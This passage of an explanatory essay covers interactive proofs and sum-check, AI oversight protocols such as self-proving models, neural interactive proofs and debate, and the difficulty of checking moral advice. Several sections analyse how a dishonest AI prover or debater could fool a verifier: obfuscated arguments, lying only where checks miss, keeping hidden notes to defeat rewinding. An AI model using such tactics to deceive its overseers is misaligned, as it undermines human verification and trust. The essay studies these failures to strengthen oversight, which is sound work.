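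No variables remain, so the verifier calculates g(10, 7) itself. It gets 10 + 140 = 150, which is 49 in this field. Since 18 is not 49, it rejects the claim. This is the only value of g that the verifier calculates.

Sending other expressions wouldn't have helped the liar much. The verifier accepts only straight lines, because neither variable in g has a power above 1. Two different lines meet at most once, so at most one of the 101 possible challenges in each round turns the liar's false claim into a true one. If that challenge comes up, the liar can answer honestly from then on and pass. The chance of this happening in at least one of the two rounds is at most 1/101 + 1/101 = 2/101, or about 2%.

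The bound holds only if the verifier waits for each message before it draws the next challenge. A liar who knew that the first challenge would be 10 could send 59 + 89X. This polynomial's values at 0 and 1 are 59 and 47, which add up to 106, or 5 in this field, so it passes the test. At 10 it gives 40, the correct value, so later checks would not expose the lie. Once the verifier has received the message, it can announce the challenge openly, whereas in the network example it has to keep its coin toss secret.

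Failing the protocol doesn't show that a claim is false. In an example from MIT's notes, the prover claims a correct total and answers the first round correctly, but sends a wrong line in the second, so the verifier rejects. This doesn't violate completeness, which only guarantees that the verifier accepts true claims when the prover supports them properly.

### Why the size of the field matters

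The same reasoning covers longer sums. Suppose there are *m* variables, none with a power above *d*. Two different expressions of this kind in one unknown agree at no more than *d* points, so a liar's chance of success is at most

*m* × *d* / (number of elements in the field)

*Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) treats the protocol in the proof assistant Isabelle.

A larger field makes the bound smaller. The table gives the bound for the example above and for a sum with 100 variables, again with no variable raised to a power above 1.

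| Elements in the field | 2 variables | 100 variables |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | about 1 in 50 | 100 in 101 (useless) |
| 1,000,003 | about 1 in 500,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 2¹²⁷ − 1 | about 1 in 10³⁸ | about 1 in 10³⁶ |

A sum with 100 variables has 2¹⁰⁰ terms, which would take around 40 trillion years to add up at a billion terms a second. The verifier only has to run a simple test on each of 100 short messages and evaluate the original expression once. The largest field in the table uses 39-digit numbers, which computers handle easily.

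### From sums to other claims

Sum-check is useful beyond sums because many other claims can be turned into sums by rewriting their logic as arithmetic. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, then "x and y" becomes xy, "not x" becomes 1 − x, and "x or y" becomes x + y − xy. Adding up the last expression over all four combinations of 0 and 1 gives 3, the number of ways to make "x or y" true. The number of solutions to a logical puzzle with hundreds of variables can be written as the same kind of sum, so a prover can use sum-check to prove it.

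Adi Shamir extended this technique to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems for which interactive proofs exist, and PSPACE is the class that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it takes an extremely long time. One problem in this class is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limit on the number of moves. A written strategy would need a reply to every sequence of moves by the opponent. If the opponent has ten options on each of 50 turns, there are 10⁵⁰ sequences, but a prover that knows the answer can convince a verifier in a manageable number of messages.

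Shamir's prover may need an impossible amount of time. For practical use, proving a calculation honestly shouldn't take much more work than doing it. Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum came close to this in 2008 for calculations that divide well into parallel steps, mainly using sum-check. Researchers now apply such methods to AI. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a developer proves to an auditor how well a language model scores on a test. The developer has to commit to the model's weights before the auditor chooses the test texts, much as the liar had to send 5X before seeing the challenge.

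Spot checks usually work badly on anything long. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, imagine an organiser who checks a conference schedule by picking requirements at random, such as no speaker having to be in two rooms at once. If there are 200 requirements and the schedule breaks just one, the organiser needs 919 random picks from the full list for a 99% chance of finding it, so checking all 200 would be quicker.

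In 1992, Sanjeev Arora, Shmuel Safra and others proved the *PCP theorem* (PCP stands for "probabilistically checkable proof"). It shows that a prover can rewrite any formal proof in a longer, encoded form that a verifier can test by reading a few bits at random places. The verifier reads the same number of bits however long the proof is. If the claim is true and the prover has encoded a correct proof, the verifier always accepts. If the claim is false, the verifier rejects at least half the time, whatever the prover writes, and 20 repetitions reduce the chance of error to about one in a million.

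The encoding works because it spreads any mistake over a large part of the text. Sum-check does this too, since 4X and 5X differ at 100 of the 101 points. In principle, a verifier could confirm that the Riemann hypothesis has a Lean proof of a certain length by reading a few hundred bits, as long as the prover couldn't change the text after learning which bits those were.

### Conviction without understanding

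An interactive proof can convince the verifier of a claim while teaching it nothing else. In the network example, a verifier that follows the rules is told only which network it picked, which it already knew. Goldwasser and colleagues compare this to a reporter who phones a police officer about a crime. If the reporter could have typed out the same conversation at home, the call provided no knowledge. A *zero-knowledge proof* has this property even when the verifier breaks the rules to try to learn more, which requires a more careful protocol than the one above. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* that every claim with a reasonably short ordinary proof also has a zero-knowledge proof, if secure encryption is possible. So Alpöge could in principle have convinced everyone that a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis existed without revealing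 a line of it. Mathematicians would then have been practically certain that the hypothesis was true without knowing why.

### Training AI models to prove their answers

Knowing that an AI model is right 99% of the time isn't enough to know whether it is right this time. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes *self-proving models*, which give an answer and then prove it to a verifier. People write the verifier by hand and establish its soundness mathematically, which means it is unlikely to accept a wrong answer to any question from any prover, including a model that is trying to cheat.

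The idea has been tested on greatest common divisors. The greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6, and the proof consists of the two numbers −1 and 3. The verifier checks that 6 divides both 84 and 30, and that −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide this sum, so no common divisor can be larger than 6, and a wrong answer never passes the checks.

Amit and colleagues trained a very small language model, with 6.3 million parameters, on pairs of numbers up to 10,000. They then tested it on 1,000 new pairs:

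| Training | Correct answers | Answers proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none |
| Answers with proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards for proofs that pass | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers with proofs and some of the working | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The model in the second row left nearly 40% of its correct answers unproved. Finding a correct answer and proving it are separate skills, at least for a model this small. Including some of the working in the training examples helped most. The models also proved answers that needed more steps than the examples had shown.

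This was a modest test of interactive proofs, because the verifier asked no questions and any computer can find a greatest common divisor without help. Each new task would also need its own model. But rewarding a model when a verifier accepts its work has since become widespread in training large language models.

Shu and colleagues tested ten much larger models in real conversations with a verifier, on tasks that included the network problem. Every claim was true, so the models only had to prove it. A false claim would have passed with probability at most 1 in 2²³, or about one in eight million. On 40 tasks with several rounds of questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on an average of 21, and the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra on about nine.

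Many failures had little to do with mathematics. In 45% of its runs, Terra made practical errors in following the protocol or managing its tools and time. Simple advice, such as to keep a record of the verifier's messages, raised its score from 9 to 14. An expert's hints about how to approach each problem raised it to 22. Practical errors like these don't make a prover more likely to establish a false claim, though they may stop it from establishing a true one.

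Soundness is much harder to secure when the verifier is a trained model. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, train both the prover and the verifier, with the aim of handling tasks for which nobody can write an exact verifier. In their first experiment, small neural networks had to tell whether two graphs of about ten points had the same structure. Verifiers too weak to do this alone succeeded after learning to question a stronger prover. In the second experiment, GPT-4o-mini judged whether Python programs, half of which contained a subtle bug, did what their descriptions required, and GPT-4o acted as the prover. The best protocols improved the verifier's accuracy by around 11% compared with a verifier trained on its own.

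That gain is useful, but it is an average over the programs and provers tested. Nobody has proved a limit on how often a better prover could fool the same verifier. Hammond and Adam-Day say their method doesn't guarantee safety in its present form, and warn that the training partly teaches the prover to mislead. Using a language model that hasn't been trained as a verifier has similar problems. *Trust but Verify* (2026) notes that such a model may miss flaws or reject good answers on questions near the limit of its ability. Zhang and colleagues analysed simulations with pairs of language models on difficult exam questions. The answers that the verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for only some of the pairs.

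### Claims exact enough for algebra

According to Zhang and colleagues, a passed check counts as evidence only if a false claim would have had a known chance of failing it, whatever the prover said. Asking an adviser many searching questions doesn't meet this condition by itself, so it isn't yet an interactive proof. In sum-check, the chance is known because two different lines meet at most once. The verifier can use this fact only because g has an exact definition, which settles what the correct line is and lets the verifier calculate g(10, 7) at the end. For a logical claim, "true" and "false" supply only the values 1 and 0, so someone has to turn the claim into a formula that also has a value at 10, and a person's judgement doesn't come with such a formula.

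The claim can be approximate if it includes an exact limit on the error. *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*, by Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, adapts the protocol to claims that a sum is approximately equal to some number. The verifier still needs a formula for the sum and a numerical tolerance for the error.

The hospital board from the earlier example could meet these requirements for part of its decision. It could write a formula that counts every year of life as 1, whoever lives it, and ask the adviser to prove how many years each option would save according to a fixed set of medical data. The board could check the total with very little work, even if the calculation covered millions of patients and possible treatments. But this would not check the formula's premise that all years of life count equally.

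## What happens when a step of the proof depends on human judgement?

The hospital board might drop the formula that counts all years of life equally and rely on its own judgement. Suppose the adviser prepares 1,000 pairs of case notes. In each pair, one patient would benefit from the drug and the other from screening, and the board must decide whose need comes first. The adviser claims that the board would favour the screening patient in 800 of the pairs. The board could check this claim by judging all 1,000 pairs, but it would like to judge only a few.

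Theorists treat the person who makes such judgements as an *oracle*, a source of answers that the prover and verifier can both consult without seeing how it reaches them. A web search or a laboratory test can also be an oracle. In practice, an AI prover would mostly predict the answers from what it has learned about people, while the verifier would ask a real person. The simplest model assumes that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. People are less consistent, and *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) also allows for answers that vary at random.

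### Why sum-check fails

In sum-check, the verifier finishes by evaluating a formula at a random point such as (10, 7). Suppose a person's judgement replaces the formula. Let *x* be 1 if a patient is in severe pain and *y* be 1 if the patient has young children, with each being 0 otherwise. Asked whether the patient should have priority, the person says yes unless *x* and *y* are both 0. Nobody can say what the answer is when *x* is 10 and *y* is 7, because there is no such patient.

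With only four kinds of patient, the verifier could ask about all of them and find a formula that fits. These answers fit *x* + *y* − *xy*, which is −53 at (10, 7), or 48 in the field of 101 elements. But if the person had said no to patients with young children and no severe pain, the formula would have been *x*, with a value of 10 at the same point. Each of the four answers affects the value, so the verifier needs them all. If 100 such facts describe a patient, there are 2¹⁰⁰ kinds of patient, too many to ask about. The prover could offer a value for the formula, but the verifier would have to trust it without checking.

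### Proofs that work with any oracle

A result about proofs *relativises* if it still holds when prover and verifier can both consult an oracle, whatever the oracle is. IP = PSPACE doesn't relativise. Richard Chang and colleagues showed in 1994 that it fails for a random oracle, whose answer to each possible question is fixed by a coin toss. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the PCP theorem also fails once a calculation can consult an oracle.

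Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved a broader limit in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*. For some calculations that consult a random oracle, the verifier has to query the oracle roughly as many times as the calculation itself does. Exchanging messages with the prover doesn't reduce this number, and neither does assuming that the prover has limited computing power.

Suppose, for example, that the prover claims the oracle answers yes to an even number of a million questions. Changing any one answer would make the claim false. A verifier that asks 1,000 of the questions has a 1 in 1,000 chance of asking the one whose answer changed, and the other answers give no hint, because each is decided by a separate coin toss.

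Human judgement is not a series of coin tosses, so this doesn't prove that claims about it are impossible to check efficiently. A protocol might exploit some regularity in how people judge, but somebody would first have to find that regularity and show that it was reliable. The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute therefore uses the rule of thumb that a result about interactive proofs has to relativise to be relevant to AI safety (quoted in *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026).

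The team presents this as a heuristic and acknowledges that it hasn't precisely defined a "non-relativising result". It is meant for messy tasks where the verifier needs something like human judgement. Tasks with an exact checker, such as finding greatest common divisors, can use other methods. A result that relativises may also be useless, because the shared oracle represents the limits of human intuition but not those of the machine's intuition.

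### Robust calculations

Barbara and colleagues' result rules out a method that works for every calculation, but Chen and colleagues show that a single untrusted prover is enough for some calculations. Their main condition is that the calculation is *robust*, meaning its conclusion stays the same even if a small share, ε, of the oracle's answers are wrong. If ε = 10%, for example, up to a tenth of the answers can be wrong without changing the conclusion.

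Spot checks are effective when an argument is robust, meaning that many of its steps would have to be false for its conclusion to be false. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and a false conclusion. If one false step is enough to produce that conclusion, 20 random checks have a 2% chance of finding it. If at least 100 steps would have to be false, the same 20 checks have about an 88% chance of finding one.

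| False steps among 1,000 | Chance that 20 checks find one | Checks needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 990 |
| 10 | 18% | 368 |
| 100 | 88% | 43 |
| 300 | 99.9% | 13 |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the length of the argument. If a tenth of the steps are false, checking 44 at random gives a 99% chance of finding at least one false step, even if there are a billion steps.

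A prover could still cheat by making up its answers after learning which steps the verifier has picked. To prevent this, in one of Chen and colleagues' protocols the prover first lists every question in the calculation with its claimed answer, and sends the verifier a short digital fingerprint of the list. After that, it can't change an entry without the verifier noticing. Next, it proves that the claimed answers lead to the claimed conclusion. The answers are now ordinary data, so this proof needs no oracle and the methods for large calculations work again. Finally, the verifier picks 2/ε entries at random and asks the oracle those questions.

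If the conclusion is false but follows from the list, more than a fraction ε of the listed answers must be wrong. The chance that the verifier misses all of them is at most about 14%, and repeating the checks lowers that chance.

### When one answer decides the next question

The fingerprint depends on cryptography that a sufficiently powerful prover might break. Chen and colleagues also give protocols that are safe against provers with unlimited computing power, but these need more work when the questions are *adaptive*, meaning that some depend on earlier answers. For example, an adviser might ask whether a patient's pain is severe and choose the next question based on the answer.

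A dishonest prover can then give correct answers to the wrong questions. If the questions don't depend on earlier answers, the verifier can confirm that each question is the right one without consulting the oracle. If they do, the verifier also has to check all the earlier answers that led to each question.

Checking backwards level by level isn't quite enough. Even if the final conclusion may survive a few false answers, false answers early on could change many of the later questions. Several different lists might then pass as nearly correct, and the prover could switch between them depending on what the verifier asks. To prevent this, the prover has to send a checksum for each level at the start. Only one list close to the correct one can match the checksum, so the prover has to stick to it.

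The number of questions for the oracle depends on the method. Here *d* is the number of levels, and figures marked "about" omit factors such as how certain the verifier must be.

| Setting | Questions for the oracle | Safe against unlimited computing power? |
|---|---|---|
| Robust, no adaptive questions | about 1/ε | yes |
| Robust, *d* levels of questions | about *d*/ε | yes |
| Robust, *d* levels, with a fingerprint | about 1/ε | no |
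| Oracle is a low-degree polynomial | 1 | no |

The last row doesn't require robustness. If the oracle is a polynomial of fairly low degree, it has a value at every field element, which a person's judgement lacks. The prover commits to one polynomial encoding all the questions and another encoding all the answers. The verifier picks a random field element, gets the value of each polynomial there, and checks with the oracle that the second value is the right answer to the first. As in sum-check, one random point is almost always enough to expose a false list of answers. This could work for a database, since there is a standard way to extend its entries to a polynomial. Doing the same for a person would require their answer to every possible question.

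*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fingerprint with a method that suits AI provers. The verifier saves a copy of the prover's state and restores it before each question, so the prover can't adapt an answer to the other questions. This method needs only about 1/ε questions for the oracle and no cryptography, but it fails if the prover can keep notes somewhere that the verifier doesn't reset.

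Chen and colleagues tested the method with a simple image classifier as the oracle. Each calculation gave the classifier many small samples of pixels from a handwritten digit and took a majority vote on whether the digit was, say, a 7. The verifier made a median of about 76 queries to the classifier, whether the full calculation contained 256 or 67 million. Its chance of accepting a false result was less than one in a trillion. However, a majority vote over random samples is about as robust as a calculation can be, and the paper leaves open which realistic tasks are robust enough.

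Signatures can help with fragile calculations too. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026), the oracle digitally signs each answer, so anyone can confirm that the answer is genuine without asking again. But the verifier has to trust the signer. The person also has to answer every question, because the prover can't sign its own predictions, so the hospital board would again have to judge all 1,000 pairs.

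### Fragile and robust moral arguments

None of these papers is about ethics, so applying their results to moral argument is an extrapolation. The extrapolation works fairly well for the hospital's 1,000 pairs. If the board would itself favour the screening patient in no more than 500 of them, at least 300 of the adviser's 800 claims are false, and ten random checks among the 800 find a false one 99% of the time. If the conclusion depends only on a simple majority, the board could ignore the adviser and judge a random sample. The protocols become useful when the conclusion depends on the judgements in a way too complicated for the board to work out.

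If the adviser claimed only 501 pairs, one false claim could overturn the majority, so the board would have to check all 501. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about a claim that 50 of 99 published papers support some conclusion. It recommends being suspicious of any argument that depends heavily on single pieces of evidence and relies on fuzzy human judgement at every step.

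A moral argument is fragile when it depends on a chain of premises that must all be true. If each of 20 premises has an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is about 36%. This fragility matters less when the chain is short, because people can examine every premise. It becomes a serious problem when an argument has hundreds or thousands of steps, as one from a much more capable reasoner might well have.

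A case built from many reasons may be robust, but only if the reasons are independent of one another. Suppose an adviser gives 40 reasons for funding the screening programme, and all of them assume that the hospital owes nothing extra to patients already in its care. If that assumption is false, all 40 reasons may fail together.

The verifier also needs to know how the judgements combine into a conclusion. In Chen and colleagues' protocols, the verifier has a full description of the calculation, and for the 1,000 pairs the rule is a majority vote. Moral arguments seldom come with an agreed rule, and an arguer that can choose the rule after seeing the judgements may be able to reach whatever conclusion it likes.

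Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement because people make mistakes, and a conclusion that a few human errors could overturn isn't very meaningful. They suggest making tasks more robust by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. Majority voting works well against occasional, independent mistakes. If each person has a 10% chance of error, the majority answer from five people is wrong less than 1% of the time. But if a question misleads 70% of people, the majority answer from five people is wrong 84% of the time, and the majority answer from 101 people is almost always wrong.

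Spot checks therefore miss errors that most people share. In a society where nearly everyone accepted slavery, people checking random steps of an argument for it would have found little to object to. The oracle returns human judgements, which may not track moral truth, so even a perfect protocol would show only that an argument agrees with what people would say about its steps.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

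Sometimes people can tell that an argument is wrong but not where the error is. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, which is known as the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from the same series as RSA-896. A quick test shows the number isn't prime, but nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater who wants to claim that it has no prime factors picks a number *X* and offers two premises, that there is no prime factor below *X* and that there is none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one premise is false, but would have to learn something about the factors to say which. The dishonest debater can keep dividing the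 ranges until there are thousands of premises, nearly all of them true.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would cause trouble in practice, because the two debaters' arguments look so different. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. To build one, a debater chooses a sub-claim that sounds honest, is probably true if the debater's answer is right, and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that this sub-claim supports the answer, then repeats this many times. If the answer is wrong, some of the sub-claims will almost certainly be false, but the debater doesn't need to know which.

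The judge sees a long argument. One debater says it probably contains no serious flaw, and the other says it probably does. Honest arguments can also look like this. Barnes and Christiano laid out two honest arguments that each had about 30 parts with less than half of the argument expanded, and judges often needed to be at least 99% confident about the smallest parts to reach the right verdict. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a long argument deserves trust only if random checks could find its flaws, either because the argument is small enough or because it would take many flaws to make it fail.

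Moral arguments can hide errors in a similar way. Suppose an arguer starts with saving one person's life and proceeds by a thousand small steps. Each step exchanges a benefit for a slightly smaller one that goes to many more people, and the last step concludes that curing enough mild headaches is better than saving the life. Someone might accept every step when asked about it alone, yet find the conclusion absurd. They could reasonably believe that one of the steps is wrong, without knowing which, and reject the conclusion, much as Scott Alexander rejects clever theories of ancient history. But someone who follows this policy would also reject a sound argument whose conclusion only seemed absurd.

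### Adding a second prover

In theory, two competing provers restore the verifier's power, whatever the oracle is. In *debate*, two AI systems defend opposite answers. One writes out its reasoning, the other points to a false step, and a person judges only that step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a fixed number of human judgements is enough, however long the reasoning. But the debaters must be able to write out their reasoning in steps that people could judge. Chen and colleagues add that the method needs the right incentives and two equally able debaters, one of which tells the truth. If the full reasoning is too long to write out, the debaters have to argue over summaries of it, and a dishonest debater can again use obfuscated arguments.

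Li and colleagues deal with obfuscation by making robustness one of the rules of debate. The first debater splits a claim into sub-claims and says which are true. The second debater never has to know where any flaw is. It wins immediately if it shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the sub-claims. Otherwise it picks a sub-claim at random, favouring those that matter more, and the first debater has to split that one in turn.

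Suppose the first debater says at every level that two-thirds of 99 sub-claims are true and that the majority decides. If the claim is false, at least a quarter of the sub-claims said to be true must be false, so a random pick from them has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding a false one. After three levels, the human judge has at least a 1 in 64 chance of seeing a false statement. About 290 repetitions, each with one human judgement, are enough to catch the lie 99% of the time, whereas a full check would cover nearly a million statements. If every sub-claim had to be true for the claim to hold, the claim could fail because of a single false one anywhere among them, and random picks would save almost no work compared with a full check.

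Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this kind can do much better while it treats human judgement as an oracle. Improving on it would require looking inside the oracle, for example by using the methods behind IP = PSPACE. Li and colleagues think using those methods is implausible, because it would mean being able to "read the code" of human judgement.

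## Why is there no independent check on moral conclusions?

Spot checks and debates can show, at best, that an argument agrees with human judgement. Testing people's moral judgement itself would require comparing it with something else. This kind of test is easy for weather forecasts. Sarah McGrath, a philosopher at Princeton, says in *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, that anyone can test an app's prediction of rain by going outside, without consulting another app or knowing any meteorology.

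An *independent check* tests someone's judgements in a field without using judgement in that same field. We can check a forecaster's predictions against the weather, but McGrath sees nothing similar for ethics. She gives the example of two philosophers, Peter Singer, a utilitarian, and Christine Korsgaard, a follower of Immanuel Kant. Their theories give different answers, and people who want to know which philosopher is more reliable have to use their own moral judgement.

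McGrath considers this a difference of degree. Social unrest, for instance, may be evidence that a society is unjust. But unrest is harder to interpret than rain, since a just reform can also cause it.

### The credentials problem

In 2007 Michael Cholbi argued that people who need a moral expert can never identify one. Cholbi calls this the *credentials problem*, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

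1. A moral expert is someone who very reliably gives correct moral advice.
2. To identify an expert, a person has to recognise that the advice is correct, or that the reasons for it are good.
3. Recognising either takes moral expertise, because fake experts also offer advice and reasons.
4. Non-experts therefore can't identify experts.
5. Experts can identify one another, but they don't need the advice.

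A similar argument about car mechanics would fail at step 3, because people who know nothing about engines can still tell whether the car starts.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen rejects step 5 in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*. Trained musicians ask other musicians for advice all the time, and hardly anyone is a complete beginner in ethics. In one of Nguyen's examples, a person judges most moral matters well but often fails to notice racial insensitivity. Their friend Jed also judges well on the matters they both understand, so when Jed says that a Halloween costume is insensitive, the person has good reason to believe it without seeing the problem.

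### Fields where only experts can recognise experts

Nguyen calls a field *subtle* if outsiders can't test its experts directly. Particle physics is subtle, but outsiders can check it indirectly, because nuclear engineers rely on it and anyone can see that nuclear reactors work. A subtle field that no testable field relies on is a *cognitive island*. Nguyen thinks morality is probably one, because people with bad values won't recognise good moral advice and no other field seems to depend on getting ethics right.

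Nguyen also lists number theory as a plausible subtle field, since most people can't tell a good proof from mechanically generated garbage. But proof assistants now let anyone with a large enough computer run a kernel to check Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. So a field can stop being subtle when someone invents a test, although nobody has invented one for ethics.

Without such a test, people tend to judge advisers by how often they agree with them, which can work surprisingly well. Suppose one adviser is right about 90% of yes-or-no moral questions and another about only 20%, and their mistakes are unrelated to the listener's. They would agree with the listener this often:

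| Listener is right | Agreement with the good adviser | Agreement with the bad adviser |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 58% | 44% |
| 50% of the time | 50% | 50% |
| 40% of the time | 42% | 56% |

Given enough questions, a listener who is right only 60% of the time can pick out an adviser who is right 90% of the time. But a listener who is right 40% of the time will prefer a bad adviser, and will get worse by listening. Nguyen calls this a *runaway echo chamber*, in which flawed moral beliefs lead people to advisers who reinforce the flaws. A member of the Ku Klux Klan, for example, will probably choose a bad moral adviser. This can happen without laziness or malice, even to people who are sincerely trying to do better.

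Even the better listener has no protection against a dishonest adviser who can predict the listener's answers, because the adviser could agree on every test question and lie only on the one that mattered. Agreement therefore lacks soundness, as the three-digit test for factors does.

McGrath has suggested looking at past disagreements instead. If you have usually come to agree with someone after further thought, you may have reason to trust them in the next dispute. This seems sensible among people of similar ability. But an extremely persuasive arguer will win listeners over even when wrong, so the listeners' past changes of mind don't show that the arguer is reliable.

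### Looking for a check in people's lives

Another proposal is to judge moral advice by what happens to the people who take it. If their lives improve and nothing else important has changed, the best explanation may be that the advice was correct. An adviser whose advice regularly has this effect probably has moral knowledge. Suppose a man who has bullied his brother for years takes a neighbour's advice to apologise, and a few months later the family is on good terms again. People need only elementary moral reasoning to recognise the improvement, so the adviser can still know things that they don't.

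Judging moral advice by how life goes for the person who follows it works best in easy cases. Doing the right thing often makes a person's own life worse, as when an employee loses a job for reporting fraud. A slave owner could also prosper by following advice to keep his slaves. Observers could account for the harm to the slaves by considering everyone affected, but they would then have to decide whose lives count and how to compare one person's loss with another's gain.

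If the hospital board follows its adviser and pays for screening, some dying patients will lose a few weeks of life and other people will gain years. The board can measure both effects, but the measurements won't show whether together they are an improvement, which is the question it wanted the adviser to answer.

Feedback could still expose an adviser whose advice leaves everyone miserable. Judging that result to be bad is also a moral judgement, but one that almost nobody disputes. A dishonest adviser could pass this test by giving good everyday advice and lying only about questions where people disagree about what counts as a good result.

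### Choosing between experts who disagree

In 2001 Alvin Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a layperson could use to decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust. In ethics, most of them require the layperson to make moral judgements:

| Evidence about the experts | What a layperson has to judge in ethics |
|---|---|
| Their arguments and their replies to each other | Which moral reasons are good |
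| How many other experts agree with them | Who counts as a moral expert |
| Their credentials | Whether the training makes people's moral judgement better |
| Their interests and biases | Often little that is moral, if the interest is obvious |
| Their track records | Which of their past answers were right |

A layperson who can't follow the arguments could look at which expert debates better, but Goldman treats this as an imperfect sign, and a highly persuasive arguer would make it useless. Goldman thinks track records are the most promising evidence. Pierson and Gibert asked McGrath about the record of utilitarians, some of whom defended animals, women's rights and prison reform long before most people did. McGrath agreed that this counts in favour of their view, though a fair comparison would include the records of rival schools. But people today think the utilitarians were right because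 they now agree with them, so the test relies on today's moral judgement.

Singer has proposed that a moral expert is someone who reasons logically, understands moral concepts, knows the main ethical theories and the relevant facts, and has time to think. McGrath replies that any undergraduate who paid attention in an introductory course would meet these criteria. Professors who meet them far better still disagree about all kinds of moral questions. If they split evenly on a yes-or-no question, their average accuracy on it is no better than a coin toss.

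Lohmar (2021), in *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers*, nevertheless makes a good case for the reliability of moral philosophers without assessing their conclusions. People who face a hard moral decision often gather facts, compare similar cases, look for their own biases and talk to others, because they expect to judge better afterwards. Moral philosophers do more of this and are trained in it, so they should be more reliable than the average person. That is some reason to listen to them, but it doesn't show how much more reliable they are. Lohmar also has to assume that ordinary people do somewhat better than chance on moral questions, the same assumption that the listener in the first row of the agreement table needed.

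### Reasons to suspect the other side

Evidence of bias seems to depend least on moral judgement. McGrath argues that in current moral controversies, people have no more reason to suspect error in their opponents than in themselves. But she accepts that opponents of slavery were in a better position, because they could reasonably think money from the slave trade had distorted the other side's judgement. Nobody can check independently that money distorts moral views, but it does distort people's views on other subjects, where independent checks exist.

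Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, tries to extend this to present controversies. Sherman thinks people can claim an advantage over their opponents if three conditions hold. Most people with an opinion on the matter must agree that it is an advantage, and the opponents would probably have to admit this if they thought about it. There must also be a plausible explanation of why the opponents haven't noticed that they lack it.

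Sherman offers three such advantages in defence of same-sex marriage and equality for women:

- **Openness to correction.** People who refuse to consider that they might be wrong are almost certain to keep whatever errors they have.
- **Freedom from status quo bias.** Nearly everyone believes that morality has improved at some point, and that most people resisted the improvement at first.
- **Training against common errors.** Some people have learned to watch for confirmation bias, misleading statistics and unconscious stereotypes.

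The point about the status quo relies on the moral judgement that there has been progress, but people with very different values share that judgement. The other two rely on judgements about good reasoning, and Sherman admits that there is no independent check on those either. This is still an improvement, because two sides that disagree about marriage may be able to agree that dogmatism is a fault, even if they then disagree about who is being dogmatic.

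A far more capable AI arguer might have all three of Sherman's advantages. That would be a reason to lower *m*, the earlier model's probability of an honest mistake. But an open-minded and well-trained reasoner can still lie, so the listener would learn little about *h*, the probability that the arguer is honest.

### Rejecting a premise to escape a conclusion

If the board can't test its adviser, it might hope to rely on the logic of the argument. An argument is *valid* if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. It is *sound* if it is valid and its premises are in fact true. Here is a valid argument about a surgeon, based on a standard case that came up in McGrath's interview:

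- The right action is always the one with the best consequences.
- Killing one healthy patient and giving the organs to five dying patients would have the best consequences.
- Therefore the surgeon should kill the healthy patient.

Most people find the conclusion appalling and decide that the first premise is false. A utilitarian might reject the second, because people would stop trusting hospitals. McGrath imagines a bolder utilitarian who accepts the conclusion and says that utilitarians are once again ahead of their time. All of them can agree that the argument is valid, since validity only rules out accepting both premises while rejecting the conclusion.

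The same is true of degrees of belief. Someone who gives the premises probabilities of 90% and 95% must, to be consistent, give the conclusion at least 85% (90 + 95 − 100 = 85). If they think the conclusion has only a 1% chance of being true, they can become consistent by raising that to 85%, or by keeping the second premise at 95% and lowering the first to 6% or less. An arguer can try to make the premises seem more obvious, but the listener's horror at the conclusion may be just as good a guide, and there is no independent way to find out which to trust.

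Valid arguments are still useful. *How moral philosophers can help society* (Mintz-Woo, 2025) describes moral philosophers as "Weak Moral Experts", who are good at working out what follows from moral theories but needn't know which theory is true. They can show people what accepting a theory would commit them to. People may then reasonably choose different theories because they weigh the same implications differently.

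When a prediction fails, scientists can also save the theory by rejecting some other assumption, but they still have the observation to work from. In ethics, the nearest thing to an observation is a judgement about a case, such as the surgeon's. Cholbi (2018) points out in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory* that people consult moral experts largely when those judgements are themselves in dispute, so they are asking the expert what they ought to "observe".

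### Does mathematics have the same problem?

Mathematical proofs have premises too. A kernel can check that a theorem follows from the axioms, but not that the axioms are true. Clarke-Doane (2014) argues in *Moral Epistemology* that mathematics is no better off than ethics in this respect. Someone could pick a few moral claims, call them axioms and deduce moral theorems from them. Many axioms of mathematics aren't self-evident. Under the axiom of replacement in set theory, for example, if you exchange every member of a set for something else by a definite rule, the results also form a set. Clarke-Doane thinks this axiom is plausible mainly because it lets mathematicians prove other things they already find plausible.

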